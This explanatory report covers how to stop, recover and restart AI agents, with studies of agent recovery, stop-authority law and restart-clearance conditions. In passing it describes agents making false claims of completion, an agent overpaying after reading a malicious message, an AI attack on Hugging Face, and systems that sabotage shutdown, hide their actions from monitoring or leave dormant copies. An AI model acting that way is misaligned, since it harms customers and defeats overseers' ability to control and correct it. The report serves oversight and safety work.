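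RAC adds rollback to existing agents. It logs every tool call and keeps a list of actions paired with the actions that undo them, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". If a call fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool works, RAC goes backwards through the log and undoes each action before the ones it depended on. An ordinary program controls the rollback, although RAC may use a language model to find a missing pair.

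To cancel a flight, RAC needs the confirmation number from the airline's reply. An agent stopped before the reply arrives doesn't have that number, so the method is weakest when a forced shutdown leaves it unclear whether the booking went through. Cancelling blindly is also risky, because the cancellation could arrive before the booking. When RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it would be wrong for a tool that sends email.

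Even successful compensation leaves traces, such as a cancellation fee or a customer who has seen money arrive and disappear. A compensating action can also get no response, which, as Zhu and colleagues note, leaves the shop with another uncertain outcome to investigate. Compensation requires permission to make changes, which the stop has just withdrawn.

Reconciliation is the safest place to start because it changes nothing until the facts are known. However, it takes time and depends on the outside service. It can often be finished in minutes with a payment company that keeps a searchable record, but it is impossible with a service that accepts requests and never reports on them.

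### Comparing the methods on one refund

Marla and Bhatnagar tested four recovery policies on a simulated refund that the agent was allowed to pay once. They wrote 14 scripts, covering events such as a lost reply, a delayed payment, an expired key and a withdrawn permission. They ran each script with three kinds of payment service. One recognised repeated keys for a limited time, another could be searched but acted on repeated requests, and the last gave no information about old requests. The recovery program ran on two hosts, LangGraph and Temporal, which save a workflow's progress so that it can continue after an interruption. This produced 336 histories, or 42 for each policy on each host. They checked the recovery program's actions against a record of the actual payments, which the program could not see.

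Both hosts gave the same results:

| Policy | Passed, of 42 | Reported as paid | Correctly completed | Refused | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key | 30 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Recheck permission, then send again with a new key | 36 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the original key | 31 | 27 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Look up the original and never send again | 42 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

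Simply sending the refund again produced 27 reported successes, but 12 of them paid the customer more than once. Rechecking whether the agent still had permission to pay prevented the repeat payments where it had lost that permission. The agent still paid twice in six histories where its permission was valid, because this check does not show whether the refund is still owed.

The original key prevented some duplicates, but 11 histories failed. In nine, the customer received too much because the service ignored keys or the key had expired. Six repeats went out without current permission, and some histories failed in both ways. The permission failures partly reflect Marla and Bhatnagar's strict rule that every repeat needs fresh permission, while some real systems treat a repeat as part of the action already approved.

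The policy of looking up the original request passed all 42 histories. It completed 21 refunds, more than any other policy, because the search often found that the first payment had gone through. The 15 refusals were correct because the agent had no valid permission for those refunds before it prepared them. In some histories, the host had saved the payment company's confirmation before the interruption, so the program could finish even with the uninformative service.

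The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because a policy that never resends a request cannot pay twice, and Marla and Bhatnagar count a case correctly left unknown as a pass. Their interruptions also don't include a request lost on its way to the payment company. In that case the customer gets the money only if someone sends the refund again, so a complete policy would look up the original request, wait until the answer is final, and then send a new request with fresh permission.

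One team wrote the policies, the simulated services and the scoring program, and a separate part of the study examines a product made by the team's company. The team has not published the code needed to repeat the tests. The tests used fixed scripts, one kind of action and no language model, so the scores don't show how often any policy would fail in a real shop. They do provide counterexamples showing that neither a valid permission nor a stable key is enough by itself. The two hosts agreed in all 168 comparisons, but this adds little because both ran the same recovery logic.

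### When a case should stay open

In three of the six unknown histories, the service returned no information about a request whose reply was lost. In the other three, a payment was still in transit. The program kept the refund reserved, meaning it still counted against the order and nothing else could pay it.

"Unknown" is the only accurate entry for order 90 because "paid" and "not paid" could each be false. A false "paid" is worse than "unknown" because nobody will look at the order again until the customer complains. The reservation matters as much as the label because without it, a clerk working through complaints the next morning could pay the refund while the first request was still in the queue.

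Zhu and colleagues turn this into a rule. Their program lists every situation consistent with the evidence so far and allows an action only if it would add no violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any of them. The program uses probabilities to choose among permitted actions, but never to permit a forbidden one. For order 90, the list begins with the four possibilities above. "Paid" is removed if a search finds nothing, and "queued" is removed once the ten-minute limit and the recording delay have passed. The shop may send a new refund without the old key only after both have been removed.

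The rule suits payments. Suppose a stop leaves a hundred £40 refunds unanswered, and seventy of them went through. Resending all hundred would cost the shop £2,800 in duplicates, while waiting a day would delay thirty customers' refunds. The rule works less well where delay is dangerous. If the unanswered request is a pharmacy's order for a patient's insulin, a second delivery does less harm than none. The pharmacy should resend the order, but a strict rule allows this only if someone has already declared a duplicate acceptable.

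### Holding actions back

A harness can reduce the number of unknown cases by delaying actions that nobody can undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that groups an agent's related actions and makes them final only when the whole group is ready. A reversible action, such as a hotel reservation, goes out at once, and Atomix cancels it if the group fails. An irreversible action, such as an email, waits inside the harness, and the agent receives a notice that it is queued. Actions that are easy to postpone, such as writing a local file, can also wait. Before releasing a group, Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same records can still arrive, so that two agents don't change the same order based on outdated information.

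If an email is still waiting to be sent when someone stops the agent, the operator can discard it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because another step had failed. Their system, Atomix, sent none of them. A system that relied on compensation, meaning later actions that undo earlier ones, sent 400, because an email can't be unsent. One that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work sent 200. All the methods delivered the other 500 emails, which should have gone out.

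Two older methods also released none of the unwanted emails, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email as something other than irreversible, it released 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

They also tested whether agents could finish retail customer-service tasks when each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. This is a harsh test, because a task with ten calls would have less than a 3% chance of avoiding faults. Success meant completing the task with no duplicates or leftover changes. Each method was tested on 30 tasks. Atomix succeeded in 57% of them, and six alternatives succeeded in 0 to 7%. A seventh, which replayed the work from a checkpoint, reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. This test shows no real difference between Atomix and replay in how many tasks get finished, so Atomix's advantage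 over replay is in holding back unwanted emails.

A stop can still leave doubt about what was sent, even when actions are held back. If a group contains two irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer and an email, Atomix has to release one before the other, so a stop between them leaves one sent and one unsent. Mohammadi and colleagues also don't claim that the prototype prevents every duplicate after a crash. Holding actions back also causes delays. If the shop had held its refunds in groups of ten until a separate program had checked the amounts, it might have caught the overpayments early, but every customer would have waited longer for the money.

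### What agents do when they recover by themselves

An operator could restart the agent and let it work out what happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. Each task ran twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover. In the main study, the outside service made the requested change but its reply was lost, as may have happened with order 90.

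Two small open models attempted 12 tasks in 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one run with a fault. They completed 83.54% of the normal runs. They recovered from the fault in only 46.72% of the pairs where the normal run succeeded. Agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of their trials.

Adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate from 42.77% to 53.49%, but with only 12 tasks the difference is too uncertain to rely on. Just three of the 12 services recognised the keys. Sah and colleagues then tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which recovered in 33.20% of cases with the same partial support. Their recovery rate rose to 97.24%, and the duplicates disappeared, when every service recognised the keys. When a reply goes missing, the service's support for keys can therefore matter far more than the choice of model. A shop choosing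 a payment company has reason to ask how long the company stores keys.

Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. By retrying, the commercial models recovered in 78.44% of cases when the fault came before the service had changed anything, compared with 21.48% when it came after the change but before the reply. Faults in the middle of a change were the hardest to recover from. On four multi-step tasks, neither retrying nor keys produced any recoveries, because a key prevents a repeated request but does not repair a half-finished job.

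Checking the service before acting recovered 25.89% of these cases, all in one task, where the agent could see which part was finished and continue from there. Another task used Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The interrupted operation had left a lock that blocked further changes, and checking did not remove it. Checking a service therefore helps only if there is also a permitted way to repair it. The tests used simulated services with one fault per run. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study, so its results are exploratory.

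UndoBench introduces its faults deliberately. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined faults that arose naturally in AppWorld, a simulated collection of shopping, email and other applications. Agents in AppWorld write short programs that make several changes. A program might add a product to a basket and save an address, then fail while placing the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again. In 70.6% of 1,897 such failures, the new program repeated the earlier changes.

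Some repeated actions are harmless, so Trofimov and Novikov compared the databases before and after recovery and checked the changes against what the task allowed. They sampled 200 cases, confirmed from the databases that 145 had been partly carried out, and could judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate of such harm at 24.6% (uncertainty range 15.6% to 34.4%). Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated something, four deleted a user's data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm.

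Trofimov and Novikov also looked at who should create the idempotency keys. In a pilot with 17 cases and one local model, they had the model label its own operations. Harmful recoveries fell only from six to five, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it retried it. Calculating keys from the content of each call works better for exact repeats. On the recorded runs, such keys would have matched every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases they would also have matched calls that the task required. The shop would have the same problem if a customer returned two identical jackets and was owed two identical refunds.

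The harness should therefore assign each key before the first attempt, using something that identifies the refund owed, such as a line number in the order. This is easy for a list of refunds but much harder when an agent invents its own steps. Keys also don't prevent deletions or wrong new orders, so Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change while it recovers.

The reported rate may not apply to the best current agents. One model accounts for 77 of the 143 cases, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping application. Language models did most of the labelling, and a human author checked part of it. The pilot is too small to rule out that better instructions would get a model to reuse its labels.

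Giving the agent better advice helps. Zhu and colleagues tested two local models on 29 simulated recoveries each, first with only evidence about what had happened, then with a planning program's recommendation for the next step as well. A separate program blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The models reached a safe, provable completion in 9 of 58 cases with evidence alone and in 30 with the recommendation. With the recommendation, they also proposed fewer unsafe actions (123 instead of 317) and made fewer false claims of completion (76 instead of 218).

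Yet in a separate test without language models, the planning program and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. Planning took about 9.5 seconds of computing in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for one set of rules. An operator with a known list of outside services could therefore get much of the benefit from a short program that checks keys, looks up old requests and waits. But all these methods had a complete list of the ways each simulated service could behave, which a real shop would not have.

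Few ready-made tools exist for this work. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified offer any rollback mechanism. That count combines restoring an agent's memory, undoing part of a workflow and reversing an effect in the outside world, so the number that can reverse a real payment must be smaller. Wang and colleagues, who had a language model analyse 95 failed runs, judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. Trofimov and Novikov add that none of those runs had changed an outside system, so the share is probably lower for agents that handle money.

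### Sorting the outstanding actions

The shop can resolve the unfinished actions with a clerk and ordinary software while the agent stays stopped. It first switches off automatic retries, because a resend during the investigation would change what has been sent. It then uses the read-only account to compare every action in the agent's log with the payment company's records and the mail queue. It must also check those records and the queue for actions missing from the log, because an agent that improvises may have done something without logging it. Once the payment company's time limit and recording delay have passed, the clerk can sort the actions into four groups.

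| Group | What puts an action there | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An outside record shows that it took effect, and the shop either wants it to stand or cannot undo it | Save the receipt, update the order and do not send it again. If it was a mistake, tell the people affected |
| Never sent | The log contains no request, or the action is still in a queue that the shop controls | Discard the old instruction. Decide afresh whether the action is right, and obtain current permission before sending it |
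| Reversible | An outside record shows that it took effect, the shop does not want it, and the service offers a way to reverse it | Obtain permission for the reversal, give it its own key, and check that it worked |
| Unknown | A request went out, and no final answer has come | Keep the amount reserved, forbid a new request, and set a time to look again |

When several actions need reversing, the shop should reverse the latest first, as in the cancelled trip, so that nothing still depends on an action when it is undone. The shop should treat a request that the payment company refused, or that can no longer take effect, as if it had never been sent.

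Suppose the clerk finds receipts for the first 89 refunds, and 30 of them are too high. Of those 30, 12 are reversible because the money hasn't reached the customers' banks and the payment company can still cancel them. The other 77 payments are confirmed, including 18 overpayments that the shop can only ask customers to return. The agent never sent the last 110 refunds, and the status of order 90 is unknown.

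Cancelling a refund leaves a customer without money that the shop still owes, so each of the 12 needs a new refund for the correct amount. The shop should send it only after the payment company has confirmed the cancellation. If the shop paid first and the cancellation then failed, the customer would have both refunds. The shop can add the new refunds to the 110, all with corrected amounts and fresh approval.

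Order 90 will usually move to another group once the clerk has a final answer. If the payment company cannot give one, the case goes to a person who can telephone the company or ask the customer for a bank statement. Zhu and colleagues say such a handover should contain the exact requests, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work, the permitted actions, and the resources already used. For order 90, this fits in a short note. The agent requested £40 at 2:00:00 under a stated key, a search after 2:15 found no payment, the company gives no time limit for old requests, and nobody may pay this customer again until the company confirms in writing that the first request will not go through.

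## Authority: who may order a stop and who may permit a restart

The clerk who settles order 90 cannot decide whether the refund agent runs again. That requires clearance, an explicit decision by someone entitled to make it. The ability to stop a system, the right to stop it and the right to restart it often belong to different people. A technician at the cloud company can switch off the server that runs the shop's harness, but has no right to do so just because the refunds look high. The night manager has the right to stop the agent for that reason, but may not know how. Neither is an obvious choice to restart it, since the technician does not know what the shop owes its customers and the manager has a backlog to clear.

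### Escalators, refineries and trains

Anyone may stop an escalator. As Perez explains, anyone can see that a rider is trapped, and pressing the stop button usually makes people safer. The law deals with misuse afterwards. Under London's railway byelaws, for example, people can be fined for setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator buttons to deter pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after caught clothing strangled a rider. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons after the escalator death there in 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

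A process plant needs a different rule because an abrupt halt can cause a disaster. US law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Any other worker who notices the danger first has only the right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure them. California narrowed this gap for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

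Railways let passengers raise the alarm but leave the decision to stop to the driver. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations doesn't apply the brakes, because passengers can get out more safely at the next platform. This works only if somebody answers the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An AI company that invites outsiders to report a dangerous agent should likewise confirm that it has received their reports.

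A person authorized to stop a machine may not know what depends on it. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec fought a fire on the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut down the engine, following the railway's instructions. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

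AI agents can need any of these rules. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent overheats a connected oven while the only person at home is a child with no account. The escalator's rule fits that case, so the oven should have a switch that anyone can use. The pharmacy's database migration is more like the refinery, because a badly timed stop leaves patients unable to order medicine.

### How AI incidents ended

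To find out who stops harmful AI in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his classification rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

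Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Companies and other private organisations ordered 76 of the 241 stops, government bodies 58 and courts 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and a built-in technical cutoff, or "kill switch", stopped it in 32, the fewest of any category.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing means of stopping it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, and Perez distinguishes cases where nobody had the legal authority to use or require an available means from cases where someone would first have had to build the technology.

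| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three are two breakdowns of the same 632 incidents. The figures suggest that a law giving an official the right to stop an agent would achieve little unless it also required someone to build a way to do so. But the agentic row contains only 35 incidents, and many of those involve vehicles and robots rather than software agents.

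The machine classification was also unreliable on this point. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32. Perez has no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. He also rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five.

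His totals depend heavily on one rule, which counts deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for them is not technically feasible either. Classifying them as technical gaps would make the legal share much smaller. The database also leaves out many dangers that somebody quietly stopped, because it collects things that went wrong. The 80% figure therefore applies to reported incidents and is not the chance that a dangerous system will go unstopped.

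### What the law provides

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including international agreements and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none of the seven fully explains when operation may resume. He found no safety framework from a leading developer that provides for halting a model already running.

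Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require providers to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 20 will require them to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and Article 26(5) will require deployers to suspend use when they have "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or under what conditions the system may restart. A hospital could therefore know that it must suspend a diagnostic system but not whose approval it needs to restart it.

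Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from producing outputs, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

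- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from monitoring
- "loss of control", which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so the government might have had no power to order a stop. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left the test environment, but having to settle that question during an attack could delay the stop.

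A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, more than fourteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and a failure to answer within five days would count as a refusal.

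The bill's 13 July text has no clause on lifting an order. Both forms of review are designed for a company that thinks the order was wrong. A company that accepts the order, finds the fault and repairs it three months later has missed both review deadlines, and the bill gives it no procedure for showing that the danger has gone. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but nothing would require the Secretary to decide. The US House of Representatives has had the bill since 23 July, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed it in committee in late August.

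Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote. On 16 September Kennedy tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul did. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a delay. Paul's example is a fair warning against a vague mandate, but as the pharmacy example shows, people may also urgently need to stop prescription software.

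### Where the power to stop might lie

The developer knows the model best and can withdraw it from every customer at once. It can also act fast. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages. But a developer earns money while its model runs, and it usually judges for itself whether the evidence justifies a stop. It may also know nothing about how its customers use the model. If it blocks the pharmacy's account in the middle of the migration, it closes a website that it may not know exists. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses much of its power to stop the model. Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes him as saying that the Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors, would not affect such models as written.

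The deployer, such as the shop or the pharmacy, is the best judge of ordinary faults because it knows what the agent is for and what a stop would interrupt. But it also profits from the agent, and it often cannot stop the model or work passed to another company. Giving the duty to a night-shift employee can make things worse if that person has no real control. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame for a machine they cannot control.

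Infrastructure operators, such as cloud and payment companies, can stop an agent whose owner is unknown or refuses to act. A rule that applies to only a few of these companies can cover a great many agents. The EU's top court used the same logic in 2014 when it required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, so that the person didn't have to pursue every website. The drawback, as Perez notes, is that the company then has to weigh privacy against the public's right to information. A cloud company would find it harder to judge agents, because it can see a server's traffic but not whether a refund is correct. Like the firefighters in Quebec, it also may not know what depends on the machine it switches off.

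The argument for letting governments order a stop is that the public bears much of the harm and a company may refuse to act. Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. But governments are slow and usually know less about a system than its developer does. Some also need a court order. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a judge. The US environmental regulator can sometimes issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days. Neither process is fast enough to stop an AI agent from deleting a database in seconds, so government orders are better suited to keeping a dangerous system out of service for weeks.

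*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for catastrophes. If systems get out of control by accident, for example because many agents interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers can halt them under rules agreed beforehand. If a system is actively working against human control, the response may have to escalate to shutting down networks or power supplies. These steps could themselves do enormous damage, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for deliberate decisions authorised at the national security level.

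Each holder of stop authority has a different weakness, so letting several of them stop a system independently is safer. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March, and the US regulator, which had certified it, on 13 March. If only the US regulator had been able to ground the aircraft, it could have kept flying worldwide until then.

Giving more organisations the power to stop a system makes missed dangers less likely but wrongful stops more likely. Suppose four organisations can each stop a system, each fails to act on half of the real dangers, and each has a 5% chance a year of stopping it for no good reason. If their errors are independent, all four miss a given danger only about 6% of the time, but the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year rises to about 19%. Sharing the power widely therefore makes sense for a brief pause,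 but much less sense for withdrawing a model that hospitals use.

### Who pays for a wrongful stop

When the harm a stop would prevent, *L*, equals the cost of a false stop, *F*, the earlier rule sets the threshold for stopping at 50%. But whoever decides may not bear all of both losses. A company that bears all of *F* and a tenth of *L* gains by waiting until it is 91% sure the stop is needed. An agency that takes all the blame for *L* but bears only a tenth of *F* has reason to order a stop when it is only 9% sure. Liability can bring both thresholds closer to 50% by making the company pay for harm it failed to prevent and the agency pay for stops it should not have ordered.

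The Kill Switch Act fines companies that disobey a stop order but has no provision on compensation for a mistaken one. Going to court may not help much either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

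Full liability would make people hesitate to stop anything, because they might have to pay for a mistake. The reasonable-cause test in London's railway byelaws seems a good compromise. A night manager who stops the agent because a monitor has raised an alarm has reasonable cause, even if the alarm proves false, and should owe nothing. An agency that closes a service without stating its evidence should have to justify the order quickly or pay for the losses. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

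### When the wrong people control the switch

Attackers can misuse a stop function to shut down something essential, or they can disable the stop function before doing damage. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

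A government switch wired into every large model would be an even more attractive target, and the Kill Switch Act avoids building one. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out each order and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. A forged order would therefore have to get past the company's staff as well as its authentication checks. A reluctant company could also delay, which is presumably why the bill adds audits and heavy fines.

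Stopping and restarting should require separate keys. Someone who steals the shop's stop key can then cause an outage, which is tolerable with a fallback in place, but cannot restart an agent that the shop shut down because it was overpaying customers.

A legitimate official could misuse the power too. *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, from The Next Web, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows judicial review, but its definition of loss of control is broad. Agents often do things that nobody intended, and an administration hostile to a company could describe a minor case as the pursuit of an unintended goal. Requiring serious harm, either actual or imminent, would make such misuse harder.

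### Whether the stopper should also clear the restart

Whoever ordered a stop knows the reason for it and is well placed to judge whether that reason still applies. For example, the US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX and also decided when it could fly again, while Boeing and the airlines had to make the required changes. Similarly, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a 2023 crash, so Cruise needed the department's approval to put its driverless cars back on the road.

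Whoever ordered the stop may have a stake in whether the system restarts. A company that has stopped its own product loses money every day and will be tempted to accept weak evidence that it is fixed. An official who ordered a mistaken stop may be reluctant to admit it, and under the Kill Switch Act the same Secretary would issue the order and reconsider it. It seems best to require the agreement of whoever ordered the stop, but to leave the final decision to someone who gains nothing from an early restart. The team that runs the system would supply the evidence, and whoever ordered the stop would confirm that it addresses the original concern.

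How much of this is worthwhile depends on the cause and on the cost of being wrong.

| Stop | Who may order it | Who should clear a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Brief pause of one refund agent | Any employee on duty, or an automatic monitor | The manager responsible for refunds |
| Isolation of an agent that may be under an attacker's control | The shop's security staff | Security staff, together with a manager outside the refund team |
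| Withdrawal of a model by its developer | The developer | A reviewer independent of the product team, then each customer for its own agents |
| Withdrawal under a government order | The agency named in law | The agency, then the developer and each customer |

Gruetzemacher explains why to be stricter when a system may have worked against its operators. If they lift the containment before removing the threat, they will face it again, perhaps with dormant copies of the system on other machines. An accidental overload leaves no hidden copies, so a quick reset is usually reasonable.

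Several stops can be in force at once, and lifting one should leave the others in place. Suppose the manager stops the refund agent, and the next day a government order takes the shop's model out of service. When the government lifts the order, the developer may offer the model again, but the shop still has to decide whether to restart its agent. If the harness restarts the agent automatically when the model returns, the overpayments resume.

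Requiring everyone's release creates the opposite danger, that a system stays off because an official has changed jobs or an agency never replies. Each stop should therefore have a named owner and a deadline by which the owner or a named deputy must renew or lift it and give reasons. If the deadline passes without a decision, the system should stay stopped and the case should go to a more senior person. The shop can wait because a clerk is paying the refunds.

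## Evidence for a restart, and return to service in stages

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the EU law that sets safety rules for machinery, requires a factory machine's emergency stop to stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it only permits a restart. Starting the machine takes another deliberate act, whatever caused the stop, and the machine must not start moving unexpectedly when power returns after a cut.

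The gap between the two acts gives someone time to look. Under the directive, the operator must be able to confirm from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the controls must prevent a start while anyone is there. If neither is possible, a warning must sound early enough for people to leave or prevent the start.

The EU's newer Machinery Regulation applies the same idea to self-driving machines. A remote supervisor may start one only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, the regulation puts the same conditions on a remote stop. AI operators shouldn't copy that part, because a supervisor who can't see the working area has more reason to stop the machine.

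Process plants have a more formal check. In the US, 29 CFR 1910.119(i) requires a "pre-startup safety review" before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified plant. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, that the operating and emergency procedures are adequate, and that the operators have finished their training. For a new plant, they also check that someone has analysed the hazards and dealt with the recommendations. For a modified plant, they check that the change went through a set procedure, which covers its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

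An emergency shutdown doesn't trigger this review by itself. If a plant restarts unchanged after one, the rules require only that it have written instructions for such a startup. If an incident could have caused a catastrophic release, the plant must start investigating within 48 hours, but the paragraph on investigations doesn't require it to wait for the findings before restarting.

Tying the review to changes is reasonable for a plant, because engineers have already analysed its hazards and a trip often means the protection worked. AI operators seldom have an analysis that good, and they usually change something after a justified stop, such as an instruction, a filter or the model. It therefore seems right to treat every restart after such a stop as the start of a modified plant.

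### Six conditions for clearance

Suppose investigators at the online shop have traced the refund agent's overpayments to the malicious message in request 43. Whoever decides whether to clear the agent to restart needs evidence on six points.

| Condition | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is understood | A copy of the agent overpays when it reads the message and stops overpaying when the message is removed | The overpayments began at about the time the message arrived |
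| The correction is tested | The corrected copy pays the right amounts despite the message and many variants of it | It handles the original message |
| The state is trusted | The new run starts from files and notes saved before request 43, and someone has checked them | The newest checkpoint loads without an error |
| Outstanding actions are settled | Every request sent before the stop has a final answer or is still on hold | The agent's log contains no errors |
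| Permissions are new | The agent has a new payment key with today's limits, and old approvals are void | The old key works again |
| Monitoring and the stop work | The monitor catches overpayments that staff have planted, and a trial stop leaves the key unusable | The dashboard is green |

An explanation of the cause also has to fit the cases that don't look suspicious. The agent paid 89 refunds, 30 of them too high, before the night manager stopped it. If any of those 30 came before request 43, the message can't be the whole cause.

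The state needs its own check because a restored agent often lacks something it needs to continue. *Safe to Resume?* examined the recovery points of agent runs from two benchmarks. In 67.2% of the runs, it found a failure that it attributes to checkpoints covering only part of what later steps need. In 67.7%, the agent's decisions after the restore could differ from the original ones. Only 2.3% had a failure involving effects outside the agent, mainly because few of the test tasks had such effects. The rate is probably far higher for an agent that pays refunds.

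The outstanding actions to settle include work that people did during the stop. A clerk has been paying refunds by hand, and if the agent starts while the clerk is halfway through an order, both may pay the refund. The clerk should finish or release each order before the start, and the harness should refuse any order that a person still holds.

Permissions have to be new because software can act on an old approval. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a live test in which an agent waited for approval before using a tool. The approval correctly ran the tool once. The testers then resumed the agent again with an edited decision, but the software ran the tool a second time with the old value. In the shop, a manager who approved a £40 refund and then corrected it to £25 could end up refunding £80. In another test, a stray second resume did nothing, so the result depends on how developers have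 built the pause. A shop can check how its own software behaves by trying both kinds of second resume on a simulated payment service.

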